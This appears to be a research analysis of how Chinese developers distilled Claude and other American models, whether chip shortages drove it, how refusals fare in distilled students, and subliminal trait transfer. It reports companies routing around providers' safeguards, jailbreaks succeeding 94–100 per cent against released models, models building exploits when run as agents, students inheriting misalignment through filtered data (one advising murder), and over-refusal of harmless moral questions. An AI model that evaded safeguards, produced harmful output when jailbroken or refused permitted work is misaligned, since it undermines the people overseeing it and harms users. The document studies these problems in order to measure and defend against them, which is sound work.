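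The first change was that teacher models became harder to distil, as OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards over the year. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason, according to The Business Times. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays Reuters' account that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work and that the company had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead.

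The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, under a rule that took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese developer could train on advanced American chips in, say, Malaysia without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on shipments.

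If Reuters' source is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 is good evidence that Z.AI relied on American teacher models for its flagship model, because losing access to something unimportant would not have held up the release. But a shortage of chips is only one possible cause of that reliance. A company with plenty of chips would also have fallen behind if it had planned its training around Claude's answers and then lost access to them.

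When its preferred teachers became difficult to use, Moonshot looked for others, so it evidently still thought outside answers were worth having. It also stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. If chips and teachers' answers can replace each other, a developer that loses teachers should want more chips. Moonshot did want more, but it was also about to lose chips, which alone would explain its search for them. Reuters' source also said that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes, so Moonshot might have started using them anyway.

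A week after the chip rule took effect, Reuters could report only forecasts of its impact. Z.AI had hoped to finish and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a source thought the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects a longer gap between releases if it loses all overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. These estimates come from anonymous people close to the companies and may be accurate, but a company that is running late has an obvious reason to blame the rule.

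In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match the performance of models with 2 to 3 trillion. Whatever the exact figure, a developer short of chips and teacher models can save compute by reusing an old model and improving its design, as well as by distilling.

### Other reasons to distil

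The most obvious alternative to scarcity as a motive for distillation is saving money. Reuters described the ability to build competitive models at substantially lower cost as a key advantage of Chinese developers, and a company with plenty of chips would also like to spend less. The two motives are easiest to tell apart in the kind of company Lambert describes in Interconnects, which has more money than it can spend on chips. Such a company would have less reason to economise on access to the teachers, but the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory accuses the Chinese companies of doing that also. Both motives are probably present, and export controls connect them by making computing power more expensive in China.

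Distillation can also save time. A good teacher model can supply worked examples in days that would take specialists months to write, and a company trying to catch up may care more about the time than the chips. Xiaomi's campaign partly fits this pattern. Xiaomi took users' conversations with its own models and had Claude produce new versions for training. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of a model partly to collect those conversations.

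Gaps in China's data industry may explain more of the distillation than a shortage of chips does. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, notes that China has relatively few counterparts to firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize, which sell expert-written data and environments for reinforcement learning. A developer that can't buy such material at home has a reason to get it from a foreign model, however many chips it has. Anthropic's case studies fit this explanation well. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, provide solutions and score training data, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct software environments from records of conversations. An American company could buy much of this work from a contractor.

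The quality of the teacher also matters. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Its supply of chips can hardly have changed overnight, so the new model must have prompted the switch. This explains MiniMax's choice of teacher, but not why it was distilling at all. Zhipu wanted the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, but settled for an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

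Developers with plenty of chips also distil, but usually from their own models. Lambert attributes much of the success of an earlier Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Opus, to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. Large developers rarely appear in disputes about distilling other companies' models, perhaps because the leader has no better model to learn from. A company with fewer chips is likely to have weaker models, and so has more to gain from a competitor's. Scarcity would then increase distillation indirectly, by leaving the company behind. Giving the same company more chips would not change its behaviour until its own models had caught up.

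### Exchanges and computing power compared

If scarcity were the main influence, developers with less computing power would use outside teachers more. The table compares Anthropic's counts with what is publicly known about each developer's computing power. The daily averages assume that each campaign lasted the whole period.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day | Public information on computing power |
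|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million | Has its own cloud-computing business |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 | Used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain V4-Pro |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 | Rents chips abroad |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 | Has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips; with MiniMax, spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did in 2025 |
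| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 | — |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 | — | See Z.AI |

Public figures for computing power are too incomplete to rank these developers. Epoch AI's spending comparison, for example, groups MiniMax and Zhipu together. But Alibaba, the heaviest user by far, is very probably better supplied with chips than Moonshot or Z.AI, so the least constrained of the three appears to have distilled the most in absolute terms.

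This does not refute the scarcity explanation, because a larger company would tend to make more exchanges anyway. A fairer measure would be exchanges per chip. Alibaba made about 6.6 times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, so if it has more than 6.6 times as many chips, it used Claude less per chip than Moonshot did. Nobody outside the two companies can estimate the ratio of their chip counts with much confidence.

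Even perfect figures for these companies would prove little unless their ranking matched the prediction almost exactly. Suppose the five with daily averages could be ranked by computing power. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the prediction and four more differ from it only by swapping two adjacent companies, so a ranking at least this close would turn up by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Allowing a second such swap raises the figure to almost 12 per cent.

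How the cases were selected is a bigger problem than how few there are. Every company in the table is there because Anthropic caught it distilling. A developer with few chips that doesn't use outside teachers would not appear, and neither would one that used only GPT or Gemini. Nationality also affects who gets counted. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so heavy use by a Chinese laboratory already breaches its rules, whereas an American company can be an ordinary customer. Lambert notes that providers have taken no action against smaller developers for training on their models' outputs.

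A comparison over time might avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, and CNAS describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing. Both trends fit the scarcity explanation. But Claude also became a better teacher model during these months, and the July count includes customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on. One company's traffic is not enough to separate these causes.

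### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Sources also disagree about why Chinese models have come closer to American ones. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

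CNAS argues that the companies' behaviour is evidence that distillation works, since it would be a remarkable mistake for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market to spend so much effort on something that didn't. It also cites a Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

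This is good evidence that distillation is worthwhile, but distillation could still explain only a small part of a company's progress. CNAS also overstates one comparison. It takes Lambert's estimate that the campaigns disclosed in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens and argues that, even divided among three companies, this exceeds the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal third of the estimate is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

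Lambert concluded from the February figures that Claude's effect on DeepSeek's V4 would be negligible, and that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. The much larger counts published in September weaken the general conclusion but not the one about V4, because DeepSeek released its preview of that model in April and the newly reported exchanges took place in July. Those exchanges could matter for V4's successor. None of these counts covers what DeepSeek may have taken from other American models.

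Researchers at Fudan University emphasise work that a developer cannot copy from a teacher model's answers. For instance, DeepSeek changed the internal design of its models to make attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, more efficient. The teacher's text contains no instructions for making such changes, so this is a strong argument against the idea that distillation explains everything. The researchers also cite the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, including over 113,000 models derived from Qwen, but this is weaker evidence because popularity shows that a model is useful, not how its developer made it.

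Test scores do not resolve the disagreement. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests of science and software engineering and lag on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but developers could also produce it by spending limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, since the main reason can be one factor among several. It may not be possible to divide the credit between distillation and engineering. CNAS explains that fine-tuning on good examples lets a model solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, and so learn more from them. Suppose distillation alone would raise a model's score by 2 points, good engineering alone by 3, and the two together by 10. Without distillation the model would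 lose 7 of the 10 points, and without engineering it would lose 8. An official could then correctly say that most of the progress depended on distillation, and an engineer could correctly say the same of engineering.

The delays of November offer a rough check on the official's view. A partial loss of teacher models apparently contributed to Z.AI's delay of some weeks, while Moonshot expected a complete loss of overseas chips to delay each of its major releases by six months or more. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that chips matter more, but the companies differ, one loss was partial and the other total, and Z.AI presumably still had all the text it had collected before the safeguards improved.

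### Data that could settle the question

To find out whether scarcity causes distillation, researchers would need monthly records for each developer of the chips it owned or rented and the text it obtained from every outside teacher. They would also need a change in the supply of chips that affected some developers more than others. The November rule may be such a change, because Moonshot depends on rented chips abroad and Z.AI has started to use its own data centre. Let $D$ be the logarithm of the number of tokens a developer gets from outside teachers in a month, so that differences in $D$ stand for proportional changes. The quantity of interest is

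$$\Delta = \left(D^{\text{after}}_{\text{Moonshot}} - D^{\text{before}}_{\text{Moonshot}}\right) - \left(D^{\text{after}}_{\text{Z.AI}} - D^{\text{before}}_{\text{Z.AI}}\right)$$

A positive $\Delta$ would mean that the company more exposed to the rule increased its distillation more, or cut it less. This would support the scarcity explanation only if both companies' distillation would have changed in the same way without the rule. That is doubtful, because Moonshot has found new teachers and Z.AI may not have. The comparison would need to include more companies on each side and account for the safeguards each one faced.

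Much of this information exists, but different organisations hold it. Model providers know what they sold through their own services. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to the same models, and CNAS points out that their privacy promises can prevent the models' developers from seeing that traffic. Data-centre operators know how many chips they rent to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department should get some of that information from licence applications under the new rule. Only the Chinese developers know which answers they trained on.

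Measuring distillation's effect on progress would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. CNAS considers this out of reach for outsiders at full scale, because they have neither the base model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments and closer study of what Chinese developers tell each other and of the resellers that supply them.

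Small experiments could show how the benefit varies with the size of the student and the kind of data. They would be easier to interpret if they also included a student trained by spending the same money on chips or human-written examples, because a developer without a teacher would spend that money in some other way. The results might not stay valid for long. As CNAS notes, using a teacher to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a very different effect from using it on problems that take 10 million.

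## Whether refusals reach the student

In its February 2026 post on the distillation campaigns, Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies use against bioweapons development and cyberattacks. The post includes no measurements to support this prediction, such as refusal rates for DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or MiniMax's models, or a comparison of a student before and after training on Claude's answers. Other people's experiments can partly test the prediction.

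American companies protect their models partly with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers on the provider's own servers. A student that learns from the teacher's text cannot acquire these classifiers, so this part of the claim is true almost by definition. The student might still acquire the refusals that the teacher's own weights produce, but that has to be tested.

### What coding answers leave out

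A teacher rarely refuses coding and reasoning requests like those that dominated the February campaigns. If Claude declined one in 10,000, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain about 1,300 refusals, and a developer who kept only working code would discard them. The student would get almost no direct training in refusing. If it started as a base model, it would also have little existing tendency to refuse.

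A student that started as a safety-trained assistant can lose its refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that it opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90 per cent of the time and with "Okay" otherwise. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers raises the logit for "Okay", and because the same weights handle every prompt, some of the increase carries over to harmful ones. If the gap between the two logits shifts by 3 towards "Okay", the odds of refusing fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.45 to 1, so the student refuses 31 per cent of the time. Models whose refusals depend heavily on the first few words are especially vulnerable.

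Earlier research found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless text can weaken its refusals even when people, rather than a teacher model, wrote the text. A drop in refusals after distillation may therefore be a result of fine-tuning in general, although a student may also pick up weakened refusals from its teacher through harmless data.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

If ordinary answers contain too few refusals, a developer can collect more on purpose. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini. They fine-tuned several open-weight students on the answers, hoping to make them safer outside English. All the students had already had safety training. The researchers then gave the students 3,150 different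 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o label each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of these prompts.

| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

All three students became less safe on the full set of answers, though Llama's change could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs of Gemma averaged 19.7 per cent, so its rise of 16.6 points was not a fluke. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Gemma-2-2B reached 19.8 per cent when the researchers adjusted all its weights instead of using parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

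A second model classed 57 per cent of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as borderline, meaning that o1-mini engaged with the request carefully, for example by discussing a controversial piece of history or by playing along with an unsafe role-play scenario while steering it away from harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the simple refusals (last column of the table), two of the students ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma got worse by 7 points instead of 16.6. The likely explanation is that a small student learns from borderline answers to engage with a dangerous request but not where to stop. Removing them also made the training set smaller, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. Deleting the same number of answers at random would test that.

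Zhang and colleagues also suggest that distillation amplified the teacher's own weaknesses. This is less convincing, because imitating a teacher that fails 3.1 per cent of the time does not by itself produce a failure rate of 21.6 per cent. Part of the increase for Qwen3-8B reflects better language skills. Before training, 87 per cent of its Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards its Swahili was more intelligible, and the share of unsafe answers rose roughly as the share of invalid ones fell.

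The students' scores in school mathematics also fell by 5 to 8 points, and dropping the borderline answers did not fix this. A developer who distils to gain reasoning ability would lose some of that gain.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the concurrent study *To Distill or Not to Distill* found that logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, weakened safety about 50 per cent more than training on answers alone. If that holds up, a company distilling its own model can't assume that using the probabilities will preserve refusals better.

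### Teaching the rules behind a refusal

Deliberative alignment tries to give the student the judgement needed to answer borderline prompts. The teacher receives each prompt together with the safety rules that apply to it, reasons about them in writing and then answers. A separate model discards unsafe answers. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so the student has to learn to recall the relevant rules itself.

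Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers and six students. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some strong teachers did poorly with particular students, even when the two shared a base model. When the weakest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, taught a student with 14 billion, the student's scores on general tests fell by about half.

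The remaining unsafe answers seemed to come from behavior the student had before fine-tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each fine-tuned student with the same model before fine-tuning, and found that their token probabilities and internal activations were more alike when the answer was unsafe. The student often wrote out some safety reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. A later round of reinforcement learning did not remove the pattern.

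On many of the prompts where a student failed once, most of eight fresh attempts were safe. The researchers therefore generated eight answers to each prompt and chose the one whose activations least resembled the original model's, which cut the rate of successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent across three tests. This took eight times as much generation and lowered scores by an average of about 8 per cent on school mathematics and 11 per cent on general knowledge.

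An attacker can exploit the same inconsistency. If a student answers a harmful request unsafely one time in four, eight independent attempts will yield at least one unsafe answer 90 per cent of the time. Anyone running an open-weight student can try as often as they like.

### Students that learned to reason

Most distillation in the disclosed campaigns aimed at skills, so students that learned to reason from a stronger model are closer to the case in Anthropic's prediction than students that learned from refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared released reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary assistants from the same families. It grouped the reasoning models by whether developers had made them through distillation, reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The distilled group was four students that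 DeepSeek had trained on text generated by R1.

When prompts asked for harmful help, about 80 per cent of attacks failed against the ordinary assistants and 20 per cent against the distilled models. This result bears most directly on Anthropic's claim. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *THINKSAFE* that DeepSeek's distilled students with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to between 50 and 82 per cent of the prompts in three harmful sets.

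DeepSeek's model cards list base models as the starting points for these four students, so the students never had the safety training of the assistants in the comparison. The fall from 80 to 20 is therefore better evidence that a base model does not acquire robust refusals from training on a large amount of a reasoning model's text than that distillation destroys existing refusals. However, R1 is itself easy to prompt into harmful answers, so its students may have faithfully learned its weak refusals.

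On other measures, the distilled models sometimes did better than the other reasoning models, but they mostly did worse than the ordinary assistants. The table gives averages for each group.

| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned on worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 15.8% | 82.7% |
| Toxicity score under a neutral instruction | 17.7% | 20.3% | 31.4% | 41.9% |
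| Refused questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% | 16.7% | 77.4% |

The distilled models protected private information best. After examples that showed how to decline, they leaked personal details in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary assistants. They also refused more often when asked whether an everyday action was wrong, but less often when asked for something harmful or about events they could not know of.

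The 32 per cent figure probably overstates the students' caution. When Lee and colleagues gave three of the same four students harmless prompts that sound alarming, the students refused at most 1.2 per cent of them. The students may have refused the moral questions because the only answers allowed were "wrong" and "not wrong".

The ranking of methods is even less certain, because the groups overlap. The models in the last column learned from about a thousand reasoning examples that R1 wrote, so they are also response-distilled. One of the three models in the reinforcement-learning group, DeepScaleR, is DeepSeek's smallest distilled student after further training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether distillation does less damage to refusals than the alternatives. It does suggest that two students of the same teacher can refuse very differently, depending on the amount of data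 and the starting model.

Kini and colleagues propose measuring how far training has moved a model as a warning sign. Let $P$ be the reasoning model, $Q$ the ordinary assistant, $z$ the written reasoning and $y$ the final answer. The KL divergence between the two models on a given prompt then splits into two parts:

$$D(P(z,y)\,\|\,Q(z,y)) = D(P(z)\,\|\,Q(z)) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[D(P(y\mid z)\,\|\,Q(y\mid z))\right]$$

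Reasoning is much longer than the answer, so a model can have a large divergence just because it reasons in a new style. On prompts that invite toxic replies, the smallest distilled student had moved slightly further from the assistant than DeepScaleR had, 357 against 346. Yet toxicity rose by less than 3 points in the distilled group and by almost 14 in the reinforcement-learning group. A large divergence is a reason to test a model's refusals, but the test is still needed to find out whether they have weakened.

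### Drawing refusals out of the student

Two methods from 2026 use the student's own refusals instead of an outside teacher's. In ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues, a frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt with a note that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The copy writes its own reasoning and refusal. A safety filter removes unsafe answers, and the developer trains the student on the rest without the note. The student also trains on its own answers to harmless prompts, so it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

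The argument for self-written answers is that they change the student least. Let $p$ be the original student's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that pass the filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of the ones that pass. For any other source $r$ of acceptable answers,

$$D(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the unavoidable penalty for becoming safe, and it applies to every source. An outside teacher also incurs the second, because it writes differently from the student. On harmful prompts, the note that asks for refusals adds its own penalty, so the method has an advantage there only if the note changes the student's style less than a teacher would.

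The experiments mostly support this. The researchers averaged the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth. For Qwen3-8B, this average fell from 19.6 to 4.5 per cent, and its reasoning scores did not worsen. But a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points when it learned from refusals written by a similarly sized DeepSeek student.

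ThinkSafe worked less well on the students that were least safe to begin with. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of the prompts in one test before ThinkSafe and 74 per cent after. Lee and colleagues note that the method relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, which a model built from a base model may lack.

An outside teacher can supply refusals when the developer selects them carefully. The same study tested STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that another model picked from a larger teacher's rule-guided reasoning. On the test where ThinkSafe had struggled, STAR-1 cut the rate of harmful answers by DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student from 54 to 3.5 per cent. The student also lost about 3 points on reasoning and refused 12 per cent of harmless prompts. SafeChain, a less selective set of R1's safe answers, reduced the same student's rate of harmful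 answers only to 46 per cent and raised Qwen3-8B's from 4.5 to 39 per cent. These mixed results are much like those from o1-mini's borderline answers.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs produces a teacher that refuses every request, even harmless ones. The student then writes answers to just 100 harmful prompts and learns from this teacher by on-policy distillation. To keep the student from learning to refuse everything too, the loss covers only the 50 tokens that the added direction favours most, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

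On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of attacks across seven tests fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent, and average scores on general tests barely changed. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell less, from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent. The choice of tokens matters a lot. When the researchers picked tokens from text that the unmodified Llama-3-8B had written, they got mostly paragraph breaks, and the success rate on one test rose from 1 to 75 per cent.

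SafeSteer acknowledges that its method needs a model that can already refuse. This is consistent with the reverse KL loss, which implies that on-policy distillation is poor at teaching a habit the student never shows. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on coding answers would first have to teach it to refuse some other way.

Neither method needs much computing power. ThinkSafe took about three hours on two chips for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, against 21 hours for reinforcement learning. If the time grows in proportion to size, a student with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 325 chip-hours, a little over 1 per cent of the 26,000 or so that the illustrative fine-tuning run would take. A shortage of chips may lead a developer to distil, but it is a weak reason to release the student without refusals.

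### Refusals in released Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. The American models used for comparison responded to 8 per cent.

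*Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek's later V4-Pro blocked every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a test that used only direct requests would have found no failures. But attackers with little skill got round the refusals 98 to 100 per cent of the time, in one case with an unmodified public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model.

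Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows a different pattern. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on a web browser's code. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

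The model's willingness to build exploits could come from training on agentic coding data, in which difficult technical tasks are always there to be completed. It could also arise if its developer trained refusals only on single questions, not on long tasks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network, and that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment mainly tested ability, and the two institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for it, so it does not compare refusal rates.

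K3 was well behind the best American models at building exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A teacher's refusals could contribute to such a gap. If Claude declines to write exploits, its answers contain few examples of how to do it, so the student doesn't learn the skill, but it doesn't learn to refuse either. Such a student would try to help and sometimes fail, as the institutes saw, although a model could do the same for many other reasons.

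### Distillation or the developer's choices

These evaluations show that several Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, but not that distillation weakened them. Let $R(d, s)$ be the rate of harmful answers from a model whose developer has safety practices $s$, with $d = 1$ if it trained on another company's outputs and $d = 0$ if it didn't. Comparing a Chinese developer with practices $A$ to an American one with practices $B$ gives

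$$R(1,A) - R(0,B) = \big[R(1,A) - R(0,A)\big] + \big[R(0,A) - R(0,B)\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of distillation, and the right bracket is the effect of everything else the two companies do differently. For R1-0528, the two effects total 86 points. Distillation could account for 80 of those points or none. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell, because measuring $R(0,A)$ requires a version of the model trained without any outside outputs, and no such version is available for testing.

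The testing conditions add to the right bracket. For the GLM-5.2 safeguards tests, CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters on, and ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers without filters. This fairly reflects what users encounter, since anyone who downloads the weights gets no filter. But some of the American models' refusals may have come from the filters rather than the weights.

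The exchanges Anthropic attributed to Z.ai may also have come too late to affect how GLM-5.2 handles harmful requests. They took place on 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, the first was no earlier than 15 June, one day before the model's release. Z.ai may have collected other text earlier.

There is also direct evidence that developers' choices matter. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3, released two months after GLM-5.2, added safeguards against malicious requests and had restricted the most sensitive exploit features to approved security partners. In another example, this one of political censorship, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English.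 Moonshot's own training or its Chinese pretraining text is a more likely source of that difference than an American teacher, and either would show that a model's sensitivities can come from somewhere other than its teacher.

Two distilled students of about the same size can differ widely in how often they give harmful answers. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B partly by distillation from its own larger models, and DeepSeek trained its 8-billion-parameter student on R1's text. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 4.5 per cent of the prompts and DeepSeek's student to 54 per cent. Both were distilled, but they differ in teacher, starting model and later training, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

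A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same coding tasks, one with an outside teacher's answers and the other with answers written by people. Researchers would measure refusals, then put both copies through identical safety training and measure again. If the copies differed at the first measurement but not at the second, ordinary safety training would be enough to repair the damage from distillation, and a released student without refusals would reflect its developer's decision to skip that training. If the gap remained, Anthropic's prediction would hold even for a developer who tried to make the student safe.

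## How traits pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up one of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to that trait. The effect depends on which model wrote the text, whereas fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken a model's refusals no matter who wrote them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

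### Owls and number sequences

In the main experiment, the teacher and student are copies of the same model. The researchers use a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and filter out every reply that is not a correctly formatted list, so no words get through. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal in many different ways. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused the original code. Each of their teachers wrote 30,000 continuations of up to ten numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of them.

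Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model, which sometimes names owls anyway, and with a control student trained on numbers that the same model wrote without an owl prompt. When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

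The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, which are closer to what developers actually distil. To test a more worrying trait, the researchers used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. In the mathematics version, they kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. One student advised a user who had had enough of her husband to murder him in his sleep, as reported in Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

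Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later studied open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a malicious system prompt, and 29.55 per cent of the student's valid answers were misaligned.

### Why a small training step does not lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain these results. It treats a model as a long list of weights, $\theta$. The teacher and the student both start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in some direction $\Delta$:

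$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's outputs, such as its logits, for some input that has nothing to do with the trait. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at $\theta_0$. For a small $\varepsilon$, the teacher's outputs are therefore

$$f(\theta_T) \approx f(\theta_0) + \varepsilon J\Delta$$

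The student learns to match these outputs by reducing the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(\theta) - f(\theta_T)\|^2$. At the start, the gradient of this error is $J^\top(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_T))$, or about $-\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of $\eta$ the student's first step is

$$\theta_S - \theta_0 \approx \eta\varepsilon\, J^\top J\Delta$$

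The dot product of this step with $\Delta$ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction. Leaving out the positive factor $\eta\varepsilon$, it is

$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J\Delta = (J\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher's update changed these outputs at all, $J\Delta$ is not zero and the student moves towards the teacher.

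Language models minimise a negative log-likelihood instead of a squared error. This puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative. If the student trains only on sampled tokens, this holds on average, but the result can be negative for any one token.

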